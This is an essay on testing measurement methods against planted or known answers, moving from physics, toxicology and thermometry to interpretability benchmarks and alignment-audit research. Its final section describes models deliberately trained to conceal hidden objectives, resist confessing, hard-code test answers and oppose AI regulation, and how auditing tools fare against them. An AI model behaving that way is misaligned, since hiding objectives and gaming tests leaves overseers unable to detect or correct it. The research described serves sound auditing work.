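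Sometimes, however, an instrument that works on familiar cases cannot detect the target at all. Franklin takes an example from the historian Peter Galison. Physicists designed an experiment to study charged currents, a class of particle interactions that produces a high-energy particle called a muon. To avoid collecting useless data, they built an apparatus that recorded an event only if it contained a muon. The apparatus could have passed any number of tests on charged currents, but it could never have recorded neutral currents, which do not produce that muon. The team changed the design after other physicists stressed the importance of looking for neutral currents.

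### Secret signals at LIGO

Later gravitational-wave researchers routinely tested their search methods with simulated signals. LIGO, which has two detectors in the United States, works with Virgo, which has one in Italy. All three detectors use lasers to measure minute changes in distance. For some tests, a few members of these projects secretly added simulated signals. The other researchers knew that there might be a "blind injection" in the data, but not whether there was one or when.

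The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes the 2010 exercise, which used a fake signal to test the search teams. On September 16, the detectors picked up a strong signal with a rising pitch, as expected when two very dense stars or black holes spiral together. Researchers on duty recognised it almost immediately and alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. After months of analysis, the teams estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They learned that the signal was fake on March 14, 2011, when they opened a sealed envelope in a room of some 300 people.

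The exercise tested almost the whole process, including the detectors' response, the search software, the estimate of the false-alarm rate and the decision to publish. It also tested the researchers' judgment. Slides from LIGO (2017) argue that knowing a signal might be fake guarded against confirmation bias, because it gave even researchers who longed for a discovery a reason to doubt the signal.

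The test also exposed an error in the answer key. According to the envelope, the signal represented a neutron star merging with a black hole, but the analysts had concluded that it came from two black holes in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the teams traced the disagreement to the injection software, which had used an outdated model of the signal and reversed a sign at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, their analysis recovered the right values. Anyone who had graded them only against the envelope would have marked them wrong on both the type of source and its position.

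The organisers of the exercise calculated the fake signal from a theory of how merging stars behave, so finding it showed that the teams could detect what that theory predicts. The exercise did not test whether real gravitational waves match the theory. The collaboration acknowledged that the first real signal might look nothing like the fake one, and might instead be a burst from a collapsing star or something nobody had anticipated. The first wave that LIGO detected, in September 2015, did come from a merger, in this case of two black holes. The blind injection had prepared the teams well for it, but only real observations could provide evidence that nature produces such signals.

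### Comparing mechanisms

Toxicologists who use animal tests to draw conclusions about people face a problem called the extrapolator's circle. By the time they have shown that the animals are similar enough to people, they may no longer need the animals. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the simplest version. Suppose that in one population X causes Z, which causes Y. To show that the same mechanism operates in a second population, a researcher could check that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. But that would already show that X causes Y in the second population, whatever happens in the first.

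Daniel Steel's answer in *Across the Boundaries* is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the model population, then compare only selected stages of it with the target population. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on food. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so toxicologists needed to know which animal better predicted its effect on people. Liver cancer was more common among people who had eaten aflatoxin, but many of them also had hepatitis B, another cause of the disease. A trial that exposed people to the poison would have been unethical.

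Researchers instead followed what happens to aflatoxin in the body. As Trott explains in his account of Steel's book, the first phase of metabolism is similar in mice, rats and people. In the second phase, mice detoxify the product of the first very effectively, while rats and people do not. In rats, this product binds to DNA in the liver, and the affected cells have unusually high rates of one mutation. Researchers found the same mutation in human cells they exposed in the laboratory. These comparisons indicated that rats were better than mice as a model for people.

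The method avoids the circle because it requires knowing only part of the human mechanism. Steel advises comparing the stages where a difference is likely and would matter, especially a late stage that every effect must pass through. If aflatoxin affects human cells at that stage much as it affects rat cells, any earlier differences have not stopped it from reaching that stage. Researchers still need reason to think that the last step, from damaged DNA to cancer, works in people too. They had one here, because other causes of cancer also work by damaging DNA.

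Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin example is easier than many cases people care about. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed liver cancer, and the question was whether one had caused the other. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something nobody in the target population has tried. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do the same in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and some people might use them for fishing instead. If nobody in the second region has a net, existing data from the region cannot show how people there would use one. The charity could hand out some nets to find out, but that is the experiment it had hoped to avoid.

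This objection limits the method but doesn't refute it. Khosrowi points out that researchers could test the insecticide on mosquitoes from the second region, and ask people there how they would use the nets. The mosquito test checks one link of the mechanism directly. The interviews are weaker evidence, as he acknowledges, because people may misjudge their own behaviour or have a reason to misreport it.

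An intervention can also change the mechanism that researchers have compared. Trott takes an example from Steel's book, in which a new irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Most villagers gained at first. But the landowners had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, so they began renting machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Even an accurate study of the village before the project could have given the wrong prediction, because it relied on relations between landowners and labourers that the project changed.

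### Thermometers beyond their range

Early makers of thermometers had no trusted thermometer to check theirs against, as Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature*. A thermometer shows something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury, from which people infer the temperature. The inference needs a law connecting height to temperature, but testing that law would require temperatures that someone had already measured. NYU's lecture notes on the book compare three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, the alcohol one read 44 and the one filled with water read 26.

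The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to create known answers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. In a mixture he calculated to be at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 and an alcohol one 33.7, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and therefore also rejected the calculated temperatures De Luc had used to judge the thermometers.

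In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is accurate, two thermometers of that type should agree. Regnault varied details that should make no difference and looked for disagreement. When his air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, even at around 340 degrees.

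The test relies on the principle that an object has only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that give different readings cannot both be right. Thermometers that give the same reading may still share an error, like the image classifiers in the previous section. Air thermometers would share one if air did not expand evenly with temperature. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, therefore says Regnault showed that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but did not prove them correct.

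Agreement between instruments that work differently is stronger evidence, and scientists relied on it to measure extreme cold. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin's mercury thermometer read −120 degrees Fahrenheit. He trusted the reading, but the mercury had frozen. Thomas Hutchins later put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled both. The outer mercury froze first, so he could read its freezing point, about −40 degrees, while the thermometer's mercury was still liquid. This reading still depended on the assumption that mercury contracts regularly down to its freezing point.

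In 1837 Claude Pouillet supported that figure with instruments that did not use mercury. According to NYU's notes on extending the scale, he checked a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current between two metals, against an air thermometer. The thermocouple gave mercury's freezing point as −40.5 degrees Celsius, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. An expanding gas, an expanding liquid and an electric current are unlikely to go wrong by the same amount at the same temperature. Franklin makes a similar argument about microscopes, following the philosopher Ian Hacking. If microscopes that work on different physical principles show the same dots in a cell, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the instruments to have created them.

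Chang proposes that a new standard should also agree with the old one wherever both can measure. This overlap connects the new scale to familiar temperatures, but it can mislead, as it did when the potter Josiah Wedgwood tried to measure the heat of furnaces. Wedgwood used pieces of clay that shrink as they get hotter. To convert their shrinkage into degrees Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. But he had no good evidence that silver expands, or clay shrinks, at a steady rate. His conversion put the melting point of silver at 4,717 degrees Fahrenheit, whereas the modern figure is 1,763.

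Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum or the amount of ice that a hot object melts. Chang argues that each method, taken alone, had as little justification as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that their results agreed. Most of their estimates of silver's melting point fell between about 1,680 and 2,230 degrees. Scientists then used these imperfect standards to build better ones, and corrected the old ones in turn, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. This process can correct an early mistake only if later instruments can give different readings from earlier ones.

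### Trust that a source gives itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case in which no such disagreement is possible. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. Michael Titelbaum sets out how she might nonetheless convince herself that it is:

1. She looks at the gauge, sees that it reads "full", and so believes that the tank is full.
2. She notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, so the gauge is right this time.
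3. She does this many times and finds that the gauge has been right every time.
4. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

In Vogel's example, Roxanne never looks in the tank. Her only evidence about the fuel is the gauge, so she would have judged a broken gauge perfectly accurate too. Philosophers use the term "bootstrapping" for inferring a gauge's reliability from its own readings. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no evidence that the process is reliable. If Roxanne's gauge is reliable, the theory seems to imply that she can learn this just by reading it repeatedly.

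Stewart Cohen argued that the difficulty, which he called the problem of easy knowledge, extends to any theory that lets people learn from a source before they have reason to think it reliable. Suppose someone concludes that a table is red solely because it looks red. It follows that the table is not a white table under red light. But a white table under red light would have looked the same, so the person has apparently ruled out that possibility without checking the light.

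One response is to reject all reasoning of this kind. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that this goes too far, and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. Regnault's work supports restricting such reasoning rather than rejecting all of it. He also used thermometers to test thermometers, but his test could have counted against any of them, and did count against mercury thermometers, whereas Roxanne's procedure cannot count against her gauge.

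Roxanne could break out of the circle with evidence that does not come from the gauge, such as a dipstick reading. A dipstick works differently from the gauge, so the two are unlikely to share a fault. But suppose the dipstick can measure only up to half a tank. Its agreement with the gauge up to that level would not show that the gauge is right when the tank is fuller. To trust those higher readings, she could find out how the gauge works. If a float rises with the fuel and moves the needle, and nothing obstructs the float in the upper half of the tank, she has a reason to expect the gauge to work there too.

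## Interpretability methods tested on networks with built-in mechanisms

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. It is hard to tell whether their methods find the true mechanism of an ordinarily trained network, because nobody knows what that mechanism is. Some researchers therefore build networks with a mechanism they chose in advance and check whether a method can recover it.

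### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each piece of its input, and each layer adds to these lists in turn. Attention layers move information from one position in the input to another. The layers between them, called MLPs, do calculations at each position separately.

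Their main example is a program that works out, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph of operations. Here, one operation checks whether each character is "x" and another averages the results up to each position.
2. It works out which values each operation could produce.
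3. It translates each operation into a piece of network. The check concerns one position at a time, so it becomes an MLP. The average combines several positions, so it becomes attention.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that each piece runs after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves a separate part of the lists for each variable, so that variables cannot interfere with one another.
6. It writes out the weights.

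The finished network has four layers, two of which do nothing. Of the remaining two, one does the check and the other computes the average, and a good interpretability method should find which layer does which.

Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones, however. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that each variable is stored separately. Trained networks seem to store many features in the same activations, which researchers call superposition.

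### Training a network to follow a chosen mechanism

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known mechanisms, most of them taken from Tracr programs. They assign each step of the program to a component of a new network, then train the network by swapping activations between inputs and penalising any difference from the program's output after the same swap. For example, they might run the network on "xacx" but replace the output of the component assigned to the "x" check with its output for "aaaa". If the component does the check, the network should output 0 at every position, as the program does.

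Earlier researchers had used this technique, but it does not stop the rest of the network from contributing. A network meant to compute 3x + 2 could pass every such test while spare components also affected its output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second kind of swap, which replaces the activations of components that have no assigned step, and penalised the network during training if its output changed. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the expected output every time on validation data.

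They then tested five methods of circuit discovery, which search for the components and connections that carry out a task. They scored each method by its AUROC for telling connections in the true circuit from those outside it. One method, ACDC, works backward from the output and discards connections whose replacement makes little difference. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing 74 percent of the time, and higher than one from edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection at once, about 91 percent of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. A refined version of edge attribution patching did about as well as ACDC.

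This ranking may partly reflect how the team made the networks. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. A method that does badly for this reason might do better on an ordinary network.

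Realism also seems to make circuits harder to find. When Gupta and colleagues scored ACDC on components instead of connections, it did at least as well on compiled networks as on their trained ones in almost every case. They have evidence that their trained networks resemble ordinary ones. As they removed the components that ACDC had excluded, accuracy changed in much the same way in their networks as in ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.57 between compiled and ordinary networks. But the ordinary networks were equally small and did the same single tasks, while a language model does a great many tasks at once.

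The built-in circuits may also not fully describe how the networks work. When Gupta and colleagues set spare components to zero, some outputs changed. In one network, zeroing the median spare component changed 75 percent of outputs. Many researchers consider this test unreliable, because zeros can put a network into a state it never normally reaches, but Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may be "not entirely true". Their training only requires that a spare component's contribution stay the same from one input to the next, so the rest of the network could still depend on it.

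### How a sparse autoencoder works

InterpBench's networks have too few features to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are among the most popular tools in interpretability. An SAE is a separate network that tries to undo superposition. It assumes that each feature of a language model corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that only a few features are active at a time. It works as follows:

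1. It takes the activations x from one layer of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, x contains 2,304 numbers.
2. An encoder turns them into a much longer list, z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), where W_enc and b_enc are learned and f sets most entries to zero. The entries are called latents. There might be 73,728 of them, with about 160 active.
3. A decoder stores one direction for each latent. It multiplies the directions by the latents' values and adds them up, which gives a reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.
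4. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the error in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in the latents. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest latents.

Researchers have found latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that respond to legal terms or DNA sequences, and some use SAEs as auditing tools. But training rewards an SAE only for reconstructing activations with few latents. Researchers hope that an SAE cannot do this without finding the model's own features.

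Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each example by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of latents. To see whether an SAE had found a feature, they measured the cosine similarity between the feature and the closest decoder direction. This similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

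When some features were much more common than others, the reconstructions from all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while TopK recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Rarity explains only part of those low figures. Half the features appeared less than once in 2,000 examples, so an SAE could omit them with little increase in its training loss. But the same three designs also failed when every feature was equally common. In that test, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, with an explained variance of about 67 percent, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

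### Comparing autoencoders with partly random ones

Researchers have no list of a real language model's true features to compare with, but they can still check whether a method does better than chance. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of check well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as an image. The team replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced very different maps, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained network. A map that stays the same after the network has lost what it learned cannot be explaining what it learned, and researchers can see this problem without knowing what the correct map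 looks like.

Korznikov and colleagues applied the idea to SAEs by making parts of them random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights decide which activations each latent responds to.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

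They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three standard scores. For the interpretability score, one language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

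The partly random SAEs came close on all three. The paper's headline comparison is 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline, however, as the results for BatchTopK on Gemma show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
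| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version, which did best on causal editing, is also less random than its name suggests, because its limit leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the causal editing score to 0.68.

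Across two language models, fully trained SAEs beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But a sparse probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features if random directions score 0.69. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. Clearly beating all three baselines would be stronger evidence for an SAE, though it could still have found the wrong features.

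The partly random versions of TopK also scored almost as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simplified setup. They may be right, but their evidence comes from the same scores they criticise. If those scores barely differ between trained and random directions, they could also fail to reflect a real advantage of TopK.

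### Synthetic activations from 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a more realistic set of artificial activations. They start with 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, one for each feature, and produce each example in four steps:

1. Choose which features are active. The most common feature is active in about 40 percent of examples and the rarest in about 0.05 percent, and some tend to occur together.
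2. Draw a strength for each active feature.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, in which "golden retriever" might come under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
4. Add everything up: a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where dᵢ is a feature's direction, cᵢ its strength (zero if inactive) and b a constant.

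The SAE receives only the total, a, which combines contributions from about 34 features on average. It has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because researchers expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

Since the true features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can measure an SAE's quality directly. One measure pairs decoder directions with true directions and averages their cosine similarities. Another, F1, measures how well latents are active at the right times, and is 1 for a latent that makes no mistakes. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the activations on its own, had the best F1, at about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the right answers reached 0.97. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, gave the best reconstructions but matched the features poorly. When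 the team made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features even less well.

### Testing the benchmark scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same synthetic data to test the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He trained 35 SAEs and measured the rank correlation between each score and their true quality, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common true features. Separately, he tracked the scores of four SAEs as they trained on Gemma's activations, assuming that training should not make an SAE worse.

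Targeted probe perturbation measures whether an SAE keeps related concepts apart. A researcher trains four probes on the SAE's latents, each to recognise one profession from people's biographies. The researcher then sets to zero the N latents whose removal most harms one probe, such as the one for nurses. The score is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall for the other three. At the standard setting of N = 10, the score's correlation with true quality was −0.03. The correlation was 0.42 for features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, though these features should have had no relation to the score. On Gemma, the score fell during training for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more.

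Spurious correlation removal measures how well an SAE isolates an unwanted cue. Suppose a probe is trained to recognise a profession on data where everyone in that profession is a man and everyone else is a woman. It can succeed by detecting either the profession or the person's sex. The researcher removes the N latents most strongly associated with sex and tests the probe on balanced data. The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the original probe and an unbiased one that this removal closes.

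At N = 10 this score had a correlation of 0.65 with true quality, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At N = 500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs generally scored worse. Across variants of the synthetic data with different feature frequencies or strengths, the correlation at N = 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variant had only five trained SAEs. On Gemma, the score at N = 10 fell during training for two of the four SAEs.

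Sparse probing performed best, with a correlation with true quality between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved at least one feature the SAEs were expected to learn. Chanin considers sae-probes, a version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, the most reliable score. It hardly varied when he repeated it on the same SAE, and it improved steadily during training, but it was poor at distinguishing between SAEs of the same design.

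Sparse probing also misses even severe faults in an SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, because the test depends only on which latents are active and never uses the decoder. The automated interpretability score did not change either. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, the two scores that failed elsewhere, both fell almost to zero, so they did detect this fault.

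Chanin's audit applies the inference from known answers to the scores used to evaluate SAEs. He validates a score on SAEs whose true quality he can calculate, and other researchers then use it to compare SAEs whose quality nobody knows. Premise 3 must therefore hold for the score, meaning that it must track quality on real activations as it does on synthetic ones. Chanin says that passing his tests does not prove a score correct on real models. His case against the two failed scores depends less on this premise, because part of his evidence is that they fell on Gemma.

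### Does the synthetic data resemble real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend applying SynthSAEBench results to real models by noting that the benchmark reproduces five patterns researchers had already seen in those models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs isolate concepts well but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but isolate concepts poorly, and all SAEs detect concepts less accurately than probes trained on labeled examples. This check resembles Chang's requirement that a new temperature scale agree with the old one wherever both can be used.

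They also varied the overlap between features, their correlations, their frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best in nearly every variant. This consistency matters because nobody knows the right values for a language model, and a ranking that holds across many guesses is less likely to depend on a wrong one.

The five patterns are weaker evidence than they may seem, partly because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew about them beforehand, and included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had linked both to SAE failures. Predicting something new about real models would be a harder test. They have a candidate, that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit the overlap between features, but confirming it directly would require knowing a real model's features. Some of the patterns also come from SAEBench, whose scores Chanin later tested with the synthetic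 data. If some of those scores are unreliable, agreement with them is weaker evidence. The comparison with trained probes avoids this problem because it only requires text with known labels.

The ranking of designs also depends on how researchers train them. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK matched the features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best on the same benchmark, but they did not test plain TopK, and they had altered Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of latents that almost never activate.

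Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also claim, more modestly, that an SAE design that fails on SynthSAEBench is unlikely to work on a real model. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are directions, and in SynthSAEBench this is true by construction. If they are right, failure on the benchmark is informative even if success is not. But the synthetic data is harder than a real model in at least one respect. Directions overlap more in a space with fewer dimensions, and by the paper's calculation, the benchmark's features overlap more than trillions of features would in a modern large model. An SAE that fails because of this overlap might do better on a large model. Real models may be harder in other respects. Some of their features do not seem to be single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include in the synthetic data.

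### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

Researchers can also test an interpretation by using it to predict what a network will do on inputs they didn't use to form it. They don't need to know the true mechanism, because they can run the network to check the prediction.

An interpretation that predicts when an SAE's latents will be active may not predict what the language model will do, because the latents belong to the SAE. The automated interpretability score already tests descriptions of latents on unseen text, and partly random SAEs do almost as well on it as trained ones, so their descriptions do predict when a latent will be active. The SAE with the shuffled decoder had equally predictive descriptions, although its score for causal editing fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

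A more demanding test is to predict how the model's output will change when someone alters its activations. Researchers had manually identified a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". If the circuit is complete, replacing the activations of a component outside it should not change the output. Gupta and colleagues tried this with 10,000 examples and found that some components outside the circuit affected the output more often than some inside it. Replacing the activations of the first layer's MLP, which the original study had not examined, changed nearly every answer. This showed that the proposed circuit was incomplete, even though the correct one was unknown.

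Correct predictions support an interpretation only for inputs like those tested. Suppose a network reports the fraction of characters that are "x", and a researcher concludes that it counts every character so far. If every test input has ten characters or fewer, a network that looks only at the last ten would give the same answers, a problem called underspecification. The researcher can find out which mechanism the network uses by running it on a longer input, but can't do the same for behaviour that is too dangerous to test.

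## Auditing tools tested on models with planted behaviours

In an alignment audit, an auditor searches a model for behaviour its developers did not intend, often without knowing what that behaviour might be. If the auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may have no such behaviour, or the auditor may have missed it. Researchers therefore test auditing tools on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour, to see whether an auditor who hasn't been told what the behaviour is can work it out.

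In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to do whatever reward models score highly and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model, using tools that included sparse autoencoders, and three of them found the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of test requires auditors to set aside time and can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. One model and four teams are also too few to show which tools helped the teams succeed. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, uses an AI investigator instead of human auditors and 56 models instead of one.

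### How researchers plant a behaviour and score an audit

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of their 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways:

- For demonstration transcripts, they had another model act out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, added 3,000 ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned Llama to reply in the same way.
- For synthetic documents, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 invented documents, which reported that a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour in tests. When they then told Llama that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

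Other researchers use preference training, which makes the model more likely to give the preferred of two responses to the same prompt. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Many of the AuditBench models confessed when asked directly, which a model that was good at hiding something presumably wouldn't do. The team therefore used an automated attacker to draw out confessions and had another model rewrite the replies to remove them. It trained half the models to imitate the rewritten replies and the other half with KTO, a method that also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. It also trained all the models on further examples of the planted behaviour so that they would keep it. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models.

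The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and in each test it gets at most one additional tool. The team runs it 16 times on every model, so each tool's score comes from 896 audits. Only one of the investigator's ten guesses has to be right, and the wrong ones don't lower the score. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

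| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of writing. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling starts the reply with words the investigator chooses. None of them helped until the team added scaffolding, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, tries them all and returns the results.

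Honesty steering is a white-box tool, meaning it uses the model's activations. The team subtracted the activations for a dishonest reply from those for an honest one, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. They hoped this would make the model more candid, but the investigator did much worse with steering than with chat alone.

### The tool-to-agent gap

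Sheshadri and colleagues also measured what each tool's output reveals when no investigator directs the search. They found that a tool can produce good evidence of a behaviour without helping the investigator identify it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest several causes.

Sometimes the investigator hardly uses the tool it is given. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, it never tried the tool. Scaffolding helps because the investigator no longer has to think of good prompts or remember to keep trying them.

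A tool can also mislead the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those instead. Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent, had a similar effect. When the investigator could read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Its success rate fell to 30.9 percent.

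In other cases the investigator saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The team had trained one model to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder provided a good clue by picking out a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. But the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for the cheat.

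The autoencoder was more useful on a model that opposes AI regulation, where it raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. However, the team had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune its tools, which weakens the evidence. Three other tools did better on the model, with 14 or 15 successes.

An AuditBench score therefore measures how well a tool works for a particular investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. If so, the ranking in the table could change even if the tools and the audited models stay the same.

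### Results depend on the planting method

Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits when the team had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2 percent when the team had used transcripts and KTO. On that harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

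Scaffolded text completion's high overall score comes mostly from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits with the weaker concealment training and 82.6 percent with KTO. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 is likely to produce similar text when it continues a document, so the tool suits this way of planting the behaviour. The effect of the five white-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on models with KTO they lowered it by 3 or 4 points.

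Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much a planting method can give away. They compared 33 organisms with the same models before fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens, the word-sized pieces into which models divide text.
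2. At each position, average the difference, δ = mean(h_tuned − h_original), where h is the list of activations.
3. Convert δ into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt and recording which words the model predicts next.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, step 3 produced words such as "culinary", and step 4 made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a recipe. An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the two versions identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of organisms. An agent without the results did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

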